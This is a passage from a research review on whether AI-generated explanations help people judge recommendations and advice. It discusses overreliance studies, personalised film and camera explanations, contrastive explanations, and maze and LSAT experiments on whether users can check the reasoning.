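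A simpler possibility is that accuracy rose too little for the experiment to detect. Eighty people saw each kind of explanation and made 20 judgements each, so by a rough calculation the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about five percentage points or more. In the example above, a 10-point increase in both rates raised accuracy by only 4 points. The result rules out a large benefit from these explanations, but not a small benefit or a small harm.

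The share of people who outperformed the model followed a similar pattern. It was about 30% with the prediction alone and 31% with the neutral explanation, compared with 22.5% with the persuasive explanation and 24% with the extremely persuasive one. The differences were not statistically significant.

In other experiments, reasons made a bigger difference when the advice was wrong. For a 2022 pilot study of loan decisions, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues told people what result the AI system predicted for each option, such as the profit in dollars. People relied on the recommendations more than when they saw no explanation or a list of the features behind the recommendation, and the increase was largest when the recommendation was wrong. A dollar figure is a very useful reason for an investor, but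 if it comes from the same faulty prediction as the recommendation, it makes the error more convincing.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI system was correct, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the system was wrong. At that rate, explanations would reduce overall accuracy only if they lowered it by more than 17 points when the system was wrong. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy might therefore keep the explanations, even though they did not help students catch the system's mistakes.

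### A field experiment whose verdict changed

In most of these tasks, people judge cases they have no stake in. Researchers at Harvard, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, ran a field experiment with people doing real work. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 proposals from a 2024 health equity competition, deciding whether each was good enough to go on to the next round. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, recommended passing or failing each proposal. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI assistance, a bare recommendation, or a recommendation with a written reason.

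*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early working paper on the experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reported that evaluators with either kind of AI assistance were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. Reasons made no significant difference when the model recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, which concern facts an evaluator can look up in the application. On subjective criteria, which call for an opinion about the proposal's quality, evaluators followed recommendations with reasons 12 percentage points more often than those without. Experts were affected as much as other evaluators.

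The next version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covered 3,002 screening decisions and also considered their quality. Evaluators with AI assistance outperformed those without it, whether or not they saw reasons. The reasons increased compliance but did not improve decisions more than recommendations alone did, and there were signs that they led evaluators to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas. Boussioux gave the same account in an interview for the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, adding that AI assistance helped non-experts reach conclusions similar to experts'.

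Coverage of a later version, in August and September 2026, is less favourable to written reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that bare recommendations improved decision quality but written reasons did not. The reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, so they turned down more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced.

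People given reasons did better than people with no AI in the 2025 version, but apparently not in the later one. It's unclear from the coverage what changed in the analysis, but the underlying results may differ only slightly. If people given reasons did slightly better than unaided evaluators and slightly worse than those given recommendations alone, a modest change in the analysis could determine whether their improvement counts as statistically significant. In both versions, adding reasons to the recommendations increased compliance without improving decisions.

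Evaluators who saw the model's recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without a reason, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology services company Okoone. Those who never saw the recommendation happened to agree with it 54% of the time. Most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself, and the reason mainly affected which recommendations people followed. In the conference version of the 2025 abstract, evaluators with AI were "19% more likely" to align with its recommendations, but in the version reposted on the blog Ethical Psychology, the increase is 19 percentage points. A rise from 54% to about 75% fits percentage points much better.

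Rejecting more proposals is not necessarily worse. Okoone notes that the reasons also made people less likely to advance proposals the experts would have rejected. A fraud investigator might welcome that tradeoff, but a competition looking for unusual ideas would not. Whether a decision counts as wrong also depends on the opinions of four experts, who may themselves have undervalued some unusual proposals, and nobody yet knows which ventures will succeed.

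### Confidence, and the results of many studies

A reason may change how sure people feel even if it does not change their answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared a language model's internal confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. They use the term "calibration gap" for the difference in how well these two measures match the model's actual accuracy. The "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well the measures distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Readers who saw the model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence.

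So an ordinary explanation leaves out some of the information in the model's own numbers about whether the model is right. A recommender system could share this information by telling a viewer that a film is unlikely to suit them, but a platform that wants the viewer to press play has little incentive to do so.

Doctors may benefit more from explanations than the public does. In a study described by DHInsights, a health technology site, explanations written by a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic accuracy beyond the AI prediction alone, but the physicians' confidence became better matched to whether they were right. That could help in practice, since a doctor who feels unsure can order another test. Marusich and colleagues found no such improvement among the public, which suggests that readers may need background knowledge to judge what an explanation claims.

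Schemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of many experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found that people who saw AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone, but no better than people who saw only the advice. Most explanations at that time listed or highlighted the features behind a prediction. Marusich and colleagues note that their result for fluent written explanations follows the same pattern.

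Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and compared people and AI systems working together with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content. Explanations from the AI system made no significant difference.

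Despite that average, people in these experiments usually did better with AI advice than without it. But when the AI system was the better judge, people lost some of its advantage by overruling it in the wrong places. A reason that made people comply more would help in such cases. When the person was the better judge, the person and the system together tended to do better than either alone, and the same increase in compliance could do harm. Viewers choosing among films the system has already filtered for them may often be better judges than the system.

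### Why a reason makes people more compliant

People may take the ability to give a reason as a sign of competence. This is a fair rule of thumb for human advisers, since a mechanic who can explain what is wrong with a car probably knows more than one who can't. But a language model can write a fluent case for either answer, so its fluency is much weaker evidence of competence. The effect of longer explanations on confidence fits this account, as does Lane and colleagues' finding that evaluators were more likely to agree with the model when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across criteria.

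UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which 859 adults in the UK imagined receiving an unfavourable court ruling made with the help of AI. On a seven-point scale, their confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and they became less inclined to appeal. The explanations worked mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. People can reasonably want respect from a court, but feeling respected has no bearing on whether the ruling was correct, and wrong rulings are corrected through appeals.

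In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, more persuasive text did not increase reliance, so apparent competence does not fully explain why people follow advice. Perhaps any sensible reason is enough, and trying harder to persuade people makes them suspicious.

A reason may also save effort, because someone who reads why a proposal should fail may feel they have already checked it and skip the proposal itself. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), researchers tracked the eyes of people using an AI tool that suggests changes to hospital shifts. When explanations were on the screen, users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about, but they did not accept significantly more suggestions.

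People also put in less effort when they expect the advice to be good. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 CVs, some of them with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, who spent more time on each CV, were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically, and improved as they went along. The experiment varied the quality of the advice, not the reasons given for it, but a reason that makes advice seem better could have a similar effect.

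Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks in their field experiment. When the model recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who engaged more with the recommendation were more likely to overrule it, particularly if it came with a reason. A reason can therefore help someone willing to examine it. But these evaluators may have already disagreed with the model and been looking for grounds to reject its advice.

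People check an explanation only if doing so is worth the effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading task where checking the explanation was as hard as doing the task, so people just accepted the answer. Researchers also varied how easy it was to check in a series of maze experiments. Ease of checking may help explain the mixed results of Cohen and colleagues (2026). Their revised paper concludes that no kind of support works for every task, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026).

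The response times that Marusich and colleagues measured provide little evidence about whether explanations replaced independent checking. People who saw explanations did not answer faster, and those who saw the extremely persuasive ones were much slower, which might seem to count against the effort account. But timing started only when the whole explanation had appeared. Participants could study the table of facts while the text was still coming in, whereas the measured times included all the thinking done by those who saw only the prediction.

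Finally, following most of the advice may be sensible. Suppose that on two-option questions a person working alone is right 60% of the time, the AI system is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the system is right in 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of cases, and only the person is right in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, so when they disagree, the system has a 61% chance of being right. The person should therefore follow the advice even when they disagree with it, unless they have a particular reason to doubt it. They would catch none of the system's errors but would still make the best decisions available to them. Participants in the study by Marusich and colleagues followed the model more on the income task, where it was more accurate.

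This explains why people follow so much advice, including wrong advice, better than it explains the effect of adding a reason. The model was about equally accurate whether or not participants saw its explanation, so seeing one was no evidence that a prediction was right. If the explanations' content had been informative, sensible readers would have followed right predictions more and wrong ones less, or at least increased their reliance more on the right ones. The exploratory results show no such pattern. The participants may still have been reasoning sensibly from experience with human advisers, whose explanations tend to be informative. They had little chance to learn that these explanations were different, because they made only 20 judgements, with about six errors among them.

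## Whether matching the explanation to the person helps

The written reasons in those experiments were the same for every reader. A recommender system could tailor them, because it already has data on each user's tastes. A shop with room for three facts about a camera could include the weight for a hiker and the zoom for a bird photographer. The hypothesis is that a reason about something the user cares about will help most, because the user will pay attention to it and know how to interpret it.

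Some evidence suggests that reasons matched to a person's priorities are more persuasive. Tintarev and Masthoff describe an experiment by Carenini and Moore (2001) in which people were more likely to choose a house when the arguments for it matched their priorities, such as a good location. This result doesn't show that people chose better, because it is hard to test in an experiment whether they would have liked living in the house.

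### Four experiments with randomly chosen items

To find out whether personalised explanations help people judge, Tintarev and Masthoff ran four experiments, which they published together in 2012. They expected personalised explanations to work best. Participants first said how important various features were to them and, for films, named their favourite actors, directors and genres. Each then saw one of three kinds of explanation:

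- **Popularity:** a line saying whether the film was on a list of top films, or a chart of customer ratings for a camera.
- **Plain features:** a few facts about the item, chosen without regard to the participant.
- **Personalised features:** facts about whatever the participant had rated as most important, with favourite actors and directors pointed out.

The experiments used the two-rating test with a scale from 1 to 7 and a "no opinion" option. Between the two ratings, participants read Amazon reviews in the first three experiments and watched the film in the last.

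The software drew the items at random from a fixed set, so many were a poor match for the person. The personalised film explanations could also include a warning, such as that the film belonged to a genre the participant did not want to see. This makes the experiments a closer test of whether explanations help people spot bad suggestions than studies in which a system has already filtered the items.

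| Experiment | Explanation | Declined to judge | Mean absolute gap | Liking of the explanation (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, 46 people | Popularity | 8.8% | 1.38 | 2.38 |
| | Plain features | 7.2% | 1.14 | 2.50 |
| | Personalised | 3.1% | 1.40 | 3.09 |
| Films, 33 people | Plain features | 4.3% | 0.96 | 2.72 |
| | Personalised | 15.2% | 1.33 | 3.31 |
| Cameras, 47 people | Popularity | 23.9% | 1.77 | 2.83 |
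| | Plain features | 16.7% | 1.14 | 2.38 |
| | Personalised | 1.6% | 1.88 | 3.27 |
| Short films, 48 people | Popularity | 28.9% | 1.09 | 2.55 |
| | Plain features | 7.0% | 1.78 | 3.51 |
| | Personalised | 11.4% | 1.69 | 3.21 |

The camera experiment gave the clearest result. The plain explanation always listed price, brand and type (compact or SLR). The personalised explanation listed the three features, out of six, that mattered most to the participant, such as price, brand and zoom. Participants did not see the camera's name, and every camera had the same picture. They liked the personalised explanations significantly more than the plain ones and almost never declined to judge. But their first ratings were significantly further from the ratings they gave after reading the reviews than they were with plain explanations. With plain explanations, almost 45% of the ratings did not change after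 participants read the reviews.

People who saw the personalised camera explanations would have come at least as close to their later ratings by giving every camera a 5, though they couldn't have known beforehand to choose that number. Their later ratings averaged 4.95, with a standard deviation of 1.77. The mean distance from an average can never exceed the standard deviation, so rating every camera 5 would have given a mean gap of no more than about 1.77, compared with the actual 1.88. Plain features did much better than this, so they did help people tell the cameras apart.

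People underrated the cameras with every kind of explanation, by an average of 1.08 points with the personalised version and 0.78 with the plain one, so overselling does not explain why the personalised version did worse. In the film experiments, too, the personalised version undersold the films slightly more than the plain version each time. Shoppers who relied on these explanations would probably have passed over some cameras they would have liked.

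In the first film experiment, each person judged ten films. The plain version was flawed because it also indicated whether the film belonged to a genre the person liked. Participants also saw the film's cover, which may have given them as much information as the explanation. Tintarev and Masthoff corrected both problems in the second experiment and used films that divide opinion. The gap was again larger with personalised explanations, but neither difference was statistically significant. They left the popularity group out of the second analysis because seven of its twelve members had dropped out or rushed through.

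In the last experiment, instead of reading reviews, participants watched up to three of fifteen films, each 3 to 30 minutes long. Personalised features did about as well as plain ones, and the popularity line had the smallest gap. But this experiment included fewer bad matches. Most of the films were children's films, comedies or animations, and the researchers excluded people who disliked those genres and let the others skip any film they did not want to watch.

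Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that personalisation was clearly detrimental in most cases. That is a little stronger than the results justify, since the difference was significant only for cameras and most groups had about 15 people, all staff or students at a university. The experiments still make a large benefit from this kind of personalisation unlikely.

### How refusals and neutral ratings distort the measure

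Tintarev and Masthoff calculated the gaps only from items that people were willing to rate. This favours an explanation that tells people very little, because those who can't form an opinion are left out of the average. The researchers considered filling in a value for each refusal but decided against it because no single value seemed right. Trying two values still shows how much the refusals matter. The first is 3 points, the most someone can be off by if they choose the middle of the scale, as people probably will when they have to answer without enough information. The second is 6 points, the largest possible gap.

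| | Refusals left out | Each refusal counted as 3 | Each refusal counted as 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short films, popularity | 1.09 | 1.64 | 2.51 |
| Short films, plain features | 1.78 | 1.87 | 2.08 |
| Short films, personalised | 1.69 | 1.84 | 2.18 |
| Cameras, plain features | 1.14 | 1.45 | 1.95 |
| Cameras, personalised | 1.88 | 1.90 | 1.95 |

The popularity line loses most of its lead if each refusal counts as an error of 3, and comes last if each counts as 6. The camera result depends much less on how refusals are counted. Plain features stay ahead unless every refusal counts as the worst possible error, in which case the two versions tie.

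A refusal isn't necessarily bad for the user, because a shopper who says "I can't tell from this" will probably look for more information before buying. In the camera experiment, personalised explanations nearly eliminated that response and left people with less accurate opinions. In the chatbot experiments on film details, people similarly replaced "I don't know" with answers that were usually wrong.

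Neutral first ratings cause a different problem because they can make the gap smaller even when people know nothing about the films. A first rating of 4 can be at most 3 points off, while a first rating of 1 or 7 can be 6 points off. If later ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 7, someone who gives every film a 4 will have a mean gap of about 1.7, compared with about 2.3 for someone who picks numbers at random. People who saw the popularity line for short films gave ratings close to the middle (a standard deviation of 0.81, against 1.53 with plain features and 1.26 with personalised ones), which probably made their gap smaller.

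Correlation does not reward this kind of caution. It can be estimated from the standard deviations that Tintarev and Masthoff published, because

s(e − a)² = s(e)² + s(a)² − 2 × r × s(e) × s(a)

where e is the rating from the explanation, a is the later rating, s is a standard deviation and r is the correlation. For the first film experiment, the estimates come within 0.04 of the correlations in the original account, *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2008), which are 0.43 for popularity, 0.65 for plain features and 0.58 for personalised ones. In the second film experiment, the estimates are about 0.79 for plain features and 0.56 for personalised ones. For cameras, they are 0.57 and 0.36, and the chart of customer ratings scores only 0.06, about as badly as the neighbour histogram did for books.

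Plain features put the items in a better order in all three experiments that used reviews, but each difference is small enough to be due to chance. For short films, the estimates are 0.13 for plain features, 0.24 for personalised ones and 0.52 for the popularity line. A place on the list of top short films may have been informative, at least about the films people were willing to judge.

Explanations of every kind did help people form an opinion. In the short-film experiment, participants declined to judge 35.6% of the time when they saw only the title and 15.9% of the time after reading an explanation.

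### Why personalised features did not help

One possible reason is that people don't know which features predict what they will like. In the first film experiment, 75% of the personalised group chose actors as the most important feature. But a favourite actor can perform badly or appear for only two minutes, and Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that people may have expected a lot from a favourite actor and been disappointed.

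The camera results fit this account best. Price, brand and type made up only 8% of the combinations that participants in the personalised group chose, yet people who saw those three features made better judgements of the cameras. Price and type are probably good indicators of a camera's quality and purpose, while its weight is only one fact about it. A designer might therefore help people choose better by showing the features that best predict satisfaction, even if few people ask for them. Part of the advantage could come from the test itself, since brand and price may also have influenced what reviewers wrote.

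Another possibility is that a familiar name or a favourite feature makes people confident without telling them much. The low refusal rate for cameras and the lower rate in the first film experiment support this. But in the other two experiments, people who saw personalised explanations declined to judge more often than those who saw plain ones, so false confidence can't fully account for the results.

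The personalisation was also crude. A beginner who reads that a camera has an 11x zoom still does not know whether that is enough for photographing birds. For cartoons, the system named the voice actors, when participants would have learned more from hearing that the film was about Bugs Bunny. Several complained that they did not recognise the names, which may be why this was the only experiment where people did not prefer the personalised version to the plain one.

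Better data on people's preferences might not have solved the problem, since participants had entered their preferences themselves. A richer format has not clearly solved it either. Gedikli and colleagues found that a personalised tag cloud did not significantly outperform a plain one. Language models can draw much subtler connections between a film and a person's tastes, but researchers have mostly tested whether people like the resulting explanations rather than whether the explanations help them choose better.

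### Explanations that mention what someone has watched

Feng and colleagues asked participants which films they had seen, and then had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write up to 100 words about each film it recommended. The contextualised version linked the film to ones the participant had seen, for example by comparing *Ready Player One* to *The Hunger Games* and *Jumanji*. The generic version described only the recommended film, and a third group got no explanation.

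On a seven-point scale, willingness to watch averaged 4.85 with the contextualised explanation, 4.61 with no explanation and 4.36 with the generic one. The generic explanation seems to have made people slightly less willing to watch, although that drop was not significant in a regression that accounted for several ratings from the same person. The increase from the contextualised explanation remained significant.

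Matching the explanation to the person made people more willing to watch the film, but it had a smaller effect on how helpful they found the text. Feng and colleagues averaged three ratings of whether the text helped people judge how well they would like the film, helped them decide faster and was generally useful. The averages were 5.44 with the contextualised explanation, 5.34 with the generic one and 5.32 with none. The difference between the contextualised and generic versions was not significant, and nobody watched the films afterwards.

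The explanations were also unlikely to warn anyone about a poor recommendation, because the model was instructed to highlight how the film appealed to someone with the user's viewing history. It had data on which films people had seen but not on whether they had enjoyed them, so someone who hated *Divergent* could read that they would love a film because its hero resembles the one in *Divergent*. Feng and colleagues note that trust may erode when a system attributes to people tastes they do not have. Someone who notices the mistake could use it as a reason to ignore the suggestion. In follow-up interviews, one man said the explanations had made him realise that the films weren't for him.

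The sample was more attentive than a typical streaming audience. Of the 1,401 people who completed the survey, the researchers kept 759 after excluding those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering at random or responded too quickly. People browsing on a phone after work may behave more like the excluded group.

The 326-person study by Manderlier and colleagues compared three kinds of personalised explanation with no explanation. The first drew on the system's actual calculation, which represents each user as a mixture of five types of viewer. The second mentioned films the person had rated highly, and the third combined the two. Each participant saw synopses of three recommended films and gave an opinion of each film.

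Opinions of the films did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.643), but people who saw explanations tended to agree that the explanations made them more likely to watch the film. Explanations may make people more willing to try a film without raising their opinion of it, or people may misjudge what influences them. The experiment had little chance of detecting an improvement in judgement, because the system recommended only films that it predicted participants would rate at least four stars out of five.

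The same participants found explanations based on their past films more transparent than those based on the system's actual reasoning, even though the system did not directly use past films to make its recommendations. They rated the combined version less helpful for making an informed decision than either of the simpler ones. All these differences were small. Some participants could not see the connection between the films mentioned in the combined version. Participants also often complained that the explanations based on the system's reasoning could have applied to any film or any user.

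Millecamp, Naveed and colleagues (2019), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, asked 291 people to pick a song or a camera to suit a set of preferences that the researchers supplied. Some interfaces explained how each item's features compared with those preferences. These explanations changed how well supported people felt in their decision by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with an interface without them, and in opposite directions for cameras and songs. Like the language model studies, this one recorded how people felt about their choice. Tintarev and Masthoff recorded how good people thought an explanation was and how much their ratings of the item changed afterwards, but did not ask whether the explanation had helped. For cameras, people thought the personalised explanations were better than the plain ones, but their ratings changed more with the personalised ones.

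### People like reasons that agree with their own

An experiment in China suggests a possible reason why people prefer explanations that don't help them. In *User Perception of Recommendation Explanation*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2023) showed 39 people a total of 310 film recommendations with 2,536 explanations. For each film, participants saw the title and a picture, then the explanations one at a time, and then the film's details. They then said whether they wanted to watch the film and why, and marked each attribute, such as its director or country, as a point for the film, a point against it or neutral. Finally, they rated each explanation.

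Explanations that named an attribute of the film satisfied people when it was one of their own reasons for watching. A point in the film's favour appeared in 89.5% of the explanations that satisfied people and 13.7% of those that dissatisfied them.

People were rarely satisfied with explanations that named something they disliked about the film. Such explanations made up 14% of those that dissatisfied people and only 1% of those that satisfied them. About 70% of the explanations that named something the person liked were satisfying, compared with about 6% of those that named something the person disliked. These estimates combine the shares of each type of explanation with how common each level of satisfaction was. The 6% figure is based on few explanations, since only about one in twenty named something the person disliked, and some people may have rated an explanation poorly because they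 disliked the film. Still, a company that selects explanations by user satisfaction would tend to remove the ones that could help people reject a bad suggestion.

The experiment also supports the idea that personalised explanations can be less informative. Explanations gave people new information 62% of the time when the system chose the attribute that best matched their viewing history, compared with 86% when it chose the attribute most common among films in general. People were nevertheless more satisfied with the personalised choice (3.31 out of 5, compared with 2.87). This makes sense, because someone who often watches Hitchcock films will recognise his name but may already know that he directed the film. Unfamiliar information accounted for 62% of the reasons people gave for being dissatisfied with explanations of this kind.

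People liked explanations written by other people best. Sixteen volunteers studied participants' past ratings and reviews, then wrote recommendations in their own words. These raised the average wish to watch a film from 3.24 to 3.70 out of 5. Lu and colleagues report that these and some of the automatic explanations also brought people's expectations closer to the opinions they formed after reading the film's details. But they compared averages, which can become more accurate even if people get no better at telling which films they will like. Participants didn't watch the films in this experiment either.

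### When people want an explanation

People do not always want an explanation. In *Do Users Appreciate Explanations of Recommendations?* (2021), an online study with several versions of a film recommender, users wanted explanations when they were not satisfied with the recommended items, and expected them to show how well the item met their preferences.

People look for a reason mainly when a suggestion seems wrong, probably because they can just accept one they are happy with. This is also when an explanation can do the most good or the most harm. A good reason can keep users from missing a suggestion that is better than it looks, but a persuasive one can also lead them to accept a bad suggestion they were right to doubt.

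Personalised explanations may have their strongest effect when recommendations are poor. Feng and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Silva and colleagues in which 94 people compared personalised and generic film explanations written by an AI model. Personalisation made the explanations seem more effective when the recommendations were less relevant, but ratings of perceived effectiveness cannot show whether people used the explanations to reject those films. A model that has to connect a film to someone's tastes can nearly always find a connection, even if the film is a poor match.

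### Explanations that address the answer a person would have given

An explanation can also fit the way people think about a decision. Most explanations give reasons for the system's answer and ignore whatever answer the person had in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) tested explanations that focus on the difference between the system's reasoning and the answer a person would probably give.

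Suppose a shopper wants a camera for indoor parties and would probably pick the one with the most megapixels. In a one-sided explanation, the shopper reads that the recommended camera has a large sensor. In a contrastive explanation, they read that the camera they would have picked has more megapixels, but that a large sensor matters more in dim light. The shopper learns why choosing by megapixels fails here and can use that knowledge when choosing their next camera.

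Buçinca and colleagues found that contrastive explanations improved people's decision-making skills significantly more than one-sided ones did, without making their decisions less accurate. This matters because people need some knowledge of their own to notice when advice is wrong. Cognitive forcing, such as making people answer before they see the advice, is meant to get them to use what they already know, while a contrastive explanation is meant to teach them more.

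A personalised explanation, such as one that mentions a favourite actor, usually appeals to something the user already believes, while a contrastive one addresses a belief that may be mistaken. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that users might enjoy contrastive explanations less, so a designer who relies on satisfaction ratings could end up discarding them.

The method would be harder to apply to films. Tastes differ, so there is no general misconception to correct, and the system would need information about what each person would otherwise have thought. A platform could ask, as MovieLens did when it collected members' guesses about films they had not seen. It could then focus its explanations on films where the guess and the system's prediction disagree. For instance, it could tell a viewer who expects to be bored by a three-hour drama that people who gave up on similar films usually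 finished this one.

A contrastive explanation can do harm when the system is wrong and the person's first answer is correct, because it gives reasons against that answer. It may also be more convincing than a one-sided explanation because it addresses the person's actual objection. MovieLens members ranked the site's suggestions better than the site did, so on a similar system, many of the supposed misconceptions would have been good judgement.

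## When users can check the reason

A contrastive explanation gives a shopper reason to doubt their first choice, but the shopper still has to decide whether to believe the explanation. Explanations are most likely to help when they are easy to check. If a reason shows the shopper where to look, they can see at a glance a mistake that would otherwise take an hour to find.

### When a check is worth the effort

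It makes sense to check a suggestion if

(believed chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × (loss avoided) > cost of checking

Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 20% chance that a recommended camera is wrong for them. If it is, reading the full specifications would reveal the problem 80% of the time, and avoiding the mistake would save $50, so checking is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × $50 = $8. The shopper will skip the check if the reading takes $10 worth of their time, but will do it if an explanation points to the one line that matters and reduces that to $3.

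But the same explanation may also make the camera sound like a good choice. If it lowers the shopper's estimate of the chance of error from 20% to 5%, the check seems worth only $2, and the shopper skips it even though checking now costs about a third as much. An explanation encourages checking only if it lowers the cost of checking by a larger factor than it lowers the shopper's doubt. If the camera is just as likely to be wrong as before, the shopper has skipped a check that was still worth $8.

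The formula leaves out false alarms, where a check leads someone to reject a good camera. It also describes a calculation that hardly anyone does consciously, so it is useful only if people behave roughly as if they did it.

### Five experiments with mazes

There is good evidence that explanations help when users can check them, at least with puzzles. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked 731 people recruited online to find the correct one of four possible exits from a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw a path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

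The researchers varied the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the payment for a correct answer. The table shows how much each change reduced overreliance. The estimates come from a statistical model and are not percentages. An interval that excludes zero is good evidence of a real reduction.

| Change | Maze | Estimated reduction in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path to the suggestion | Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
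| | Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| | Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighting the path instead of writing it out | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Paying 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

In the easy mazes, people could find the exit themselves about as quickly as they could follow the path, so the path saved them little work. In the hard mazes, it saved them a lot, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The result for medium mazes is inconclusive because the interval includes both no effect and a fairly large one.

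The written explanations listed the moves ("left, up, right" and so on). They contained the same information as the highlighted path but were harder to check, because readers had to trace the moves through the maze themselves. Written explanations did no better than the suggestion alone at any difficulty. This is the clearest evidence for the idea that explanations help when they make a suggestion easier to check.

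A smaller experiment made the mistakes even easier to see by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but each saw only about three, so the true acceptance rate could still be several percent. The design would also be hard to copy, because a system that could detect that its path crossed a wall could suggest a different exit.

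In the last experiment, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the suggestion and earning fewer for solving it with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. They gave up more for explanations that made checking easier, whereas people often misjudge how much an explanation of a film helps them. The participants had already used the explanations on several mazes and could easily notice the effort saved.

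Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used perfect explanations, which always contained a visible flaw when the suggestion was wrong. But a recommender system can give an accurate reason for a bad suggestion, leaving the user no such flaw to notice.

### Does an explanation have to let people verify the answer?

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) make the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the system's answer. They count decisions as improved only if the person and the system together do better than either would alone. They use this standard because an explanation that merely makes people follow advice more often also raises accuracy when the advice is usually right, as the reliance formula shows.

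A maze is hard to solve, but a path drawn through it is easy to check. Some factual answers are also easy to check. If a trusted source says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, the reader can be confident in that answer. But highlighting enthusiastic phrases in a film review does not show that the review is positive, since the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Even a system that is usually wrong can help users who can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who can identify 50% of a set of images on their own, helped by a system that gets 10% right. If the person can always tell when the system is right, they will score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. With a system that is right 70% of the time, they would score 85%.

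Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanations let people verify the system's recommendation, and the person and system together outperformed either alone. In 21 others, the explanations did not let people do this, and the combination did not outperform the better of the two. The remaining three are ambiguous because people did equally well with only the system's recommendation and confidence score.

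This support is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and only five fell into the favourable group. Almost any success can be interpreted afterwards as a case where people could verify the answer. The high bar also excludes smaller benefits. An explanation that raises people's accuracy from 60% to 68% by helping them reject some wrong advice is useful to them, even if the system alone scores 70%.

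Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability, since a reason that proves the answer is useful even if the system reached it some other way. This is convincing for a single decision, but people who use the same recommender every day also need to learn when to trust it. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help them do so.

A highlighted path through a maze proves that an exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest one. Fok and Weld suggest that to check this, people would need to see the shortest path to every exit. Similarly, when a shop calls a tent the best choice for a family, people can't verify the claim from facts about that tent alone.

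### Written reasons for shapes and for arguments

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested written reasons on two tasks. In one, a visual puzzle, people chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. The other used logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. University students each answered ten questions from one task, with advice that was right six times out of ten. A separate group of 20 students received each kind of support.

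The study measured "error recovery", which means rejecting a wrong answer and choosing the right one instead. This is harder than just rejecting wrong advice, because the user must still choose among several other answers.

| Task | Support | Followed right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Advice and model's written reason | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
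| Shapes | Advice and probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Advice only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Advice and model's written reason | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Advice and expert's written reason | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
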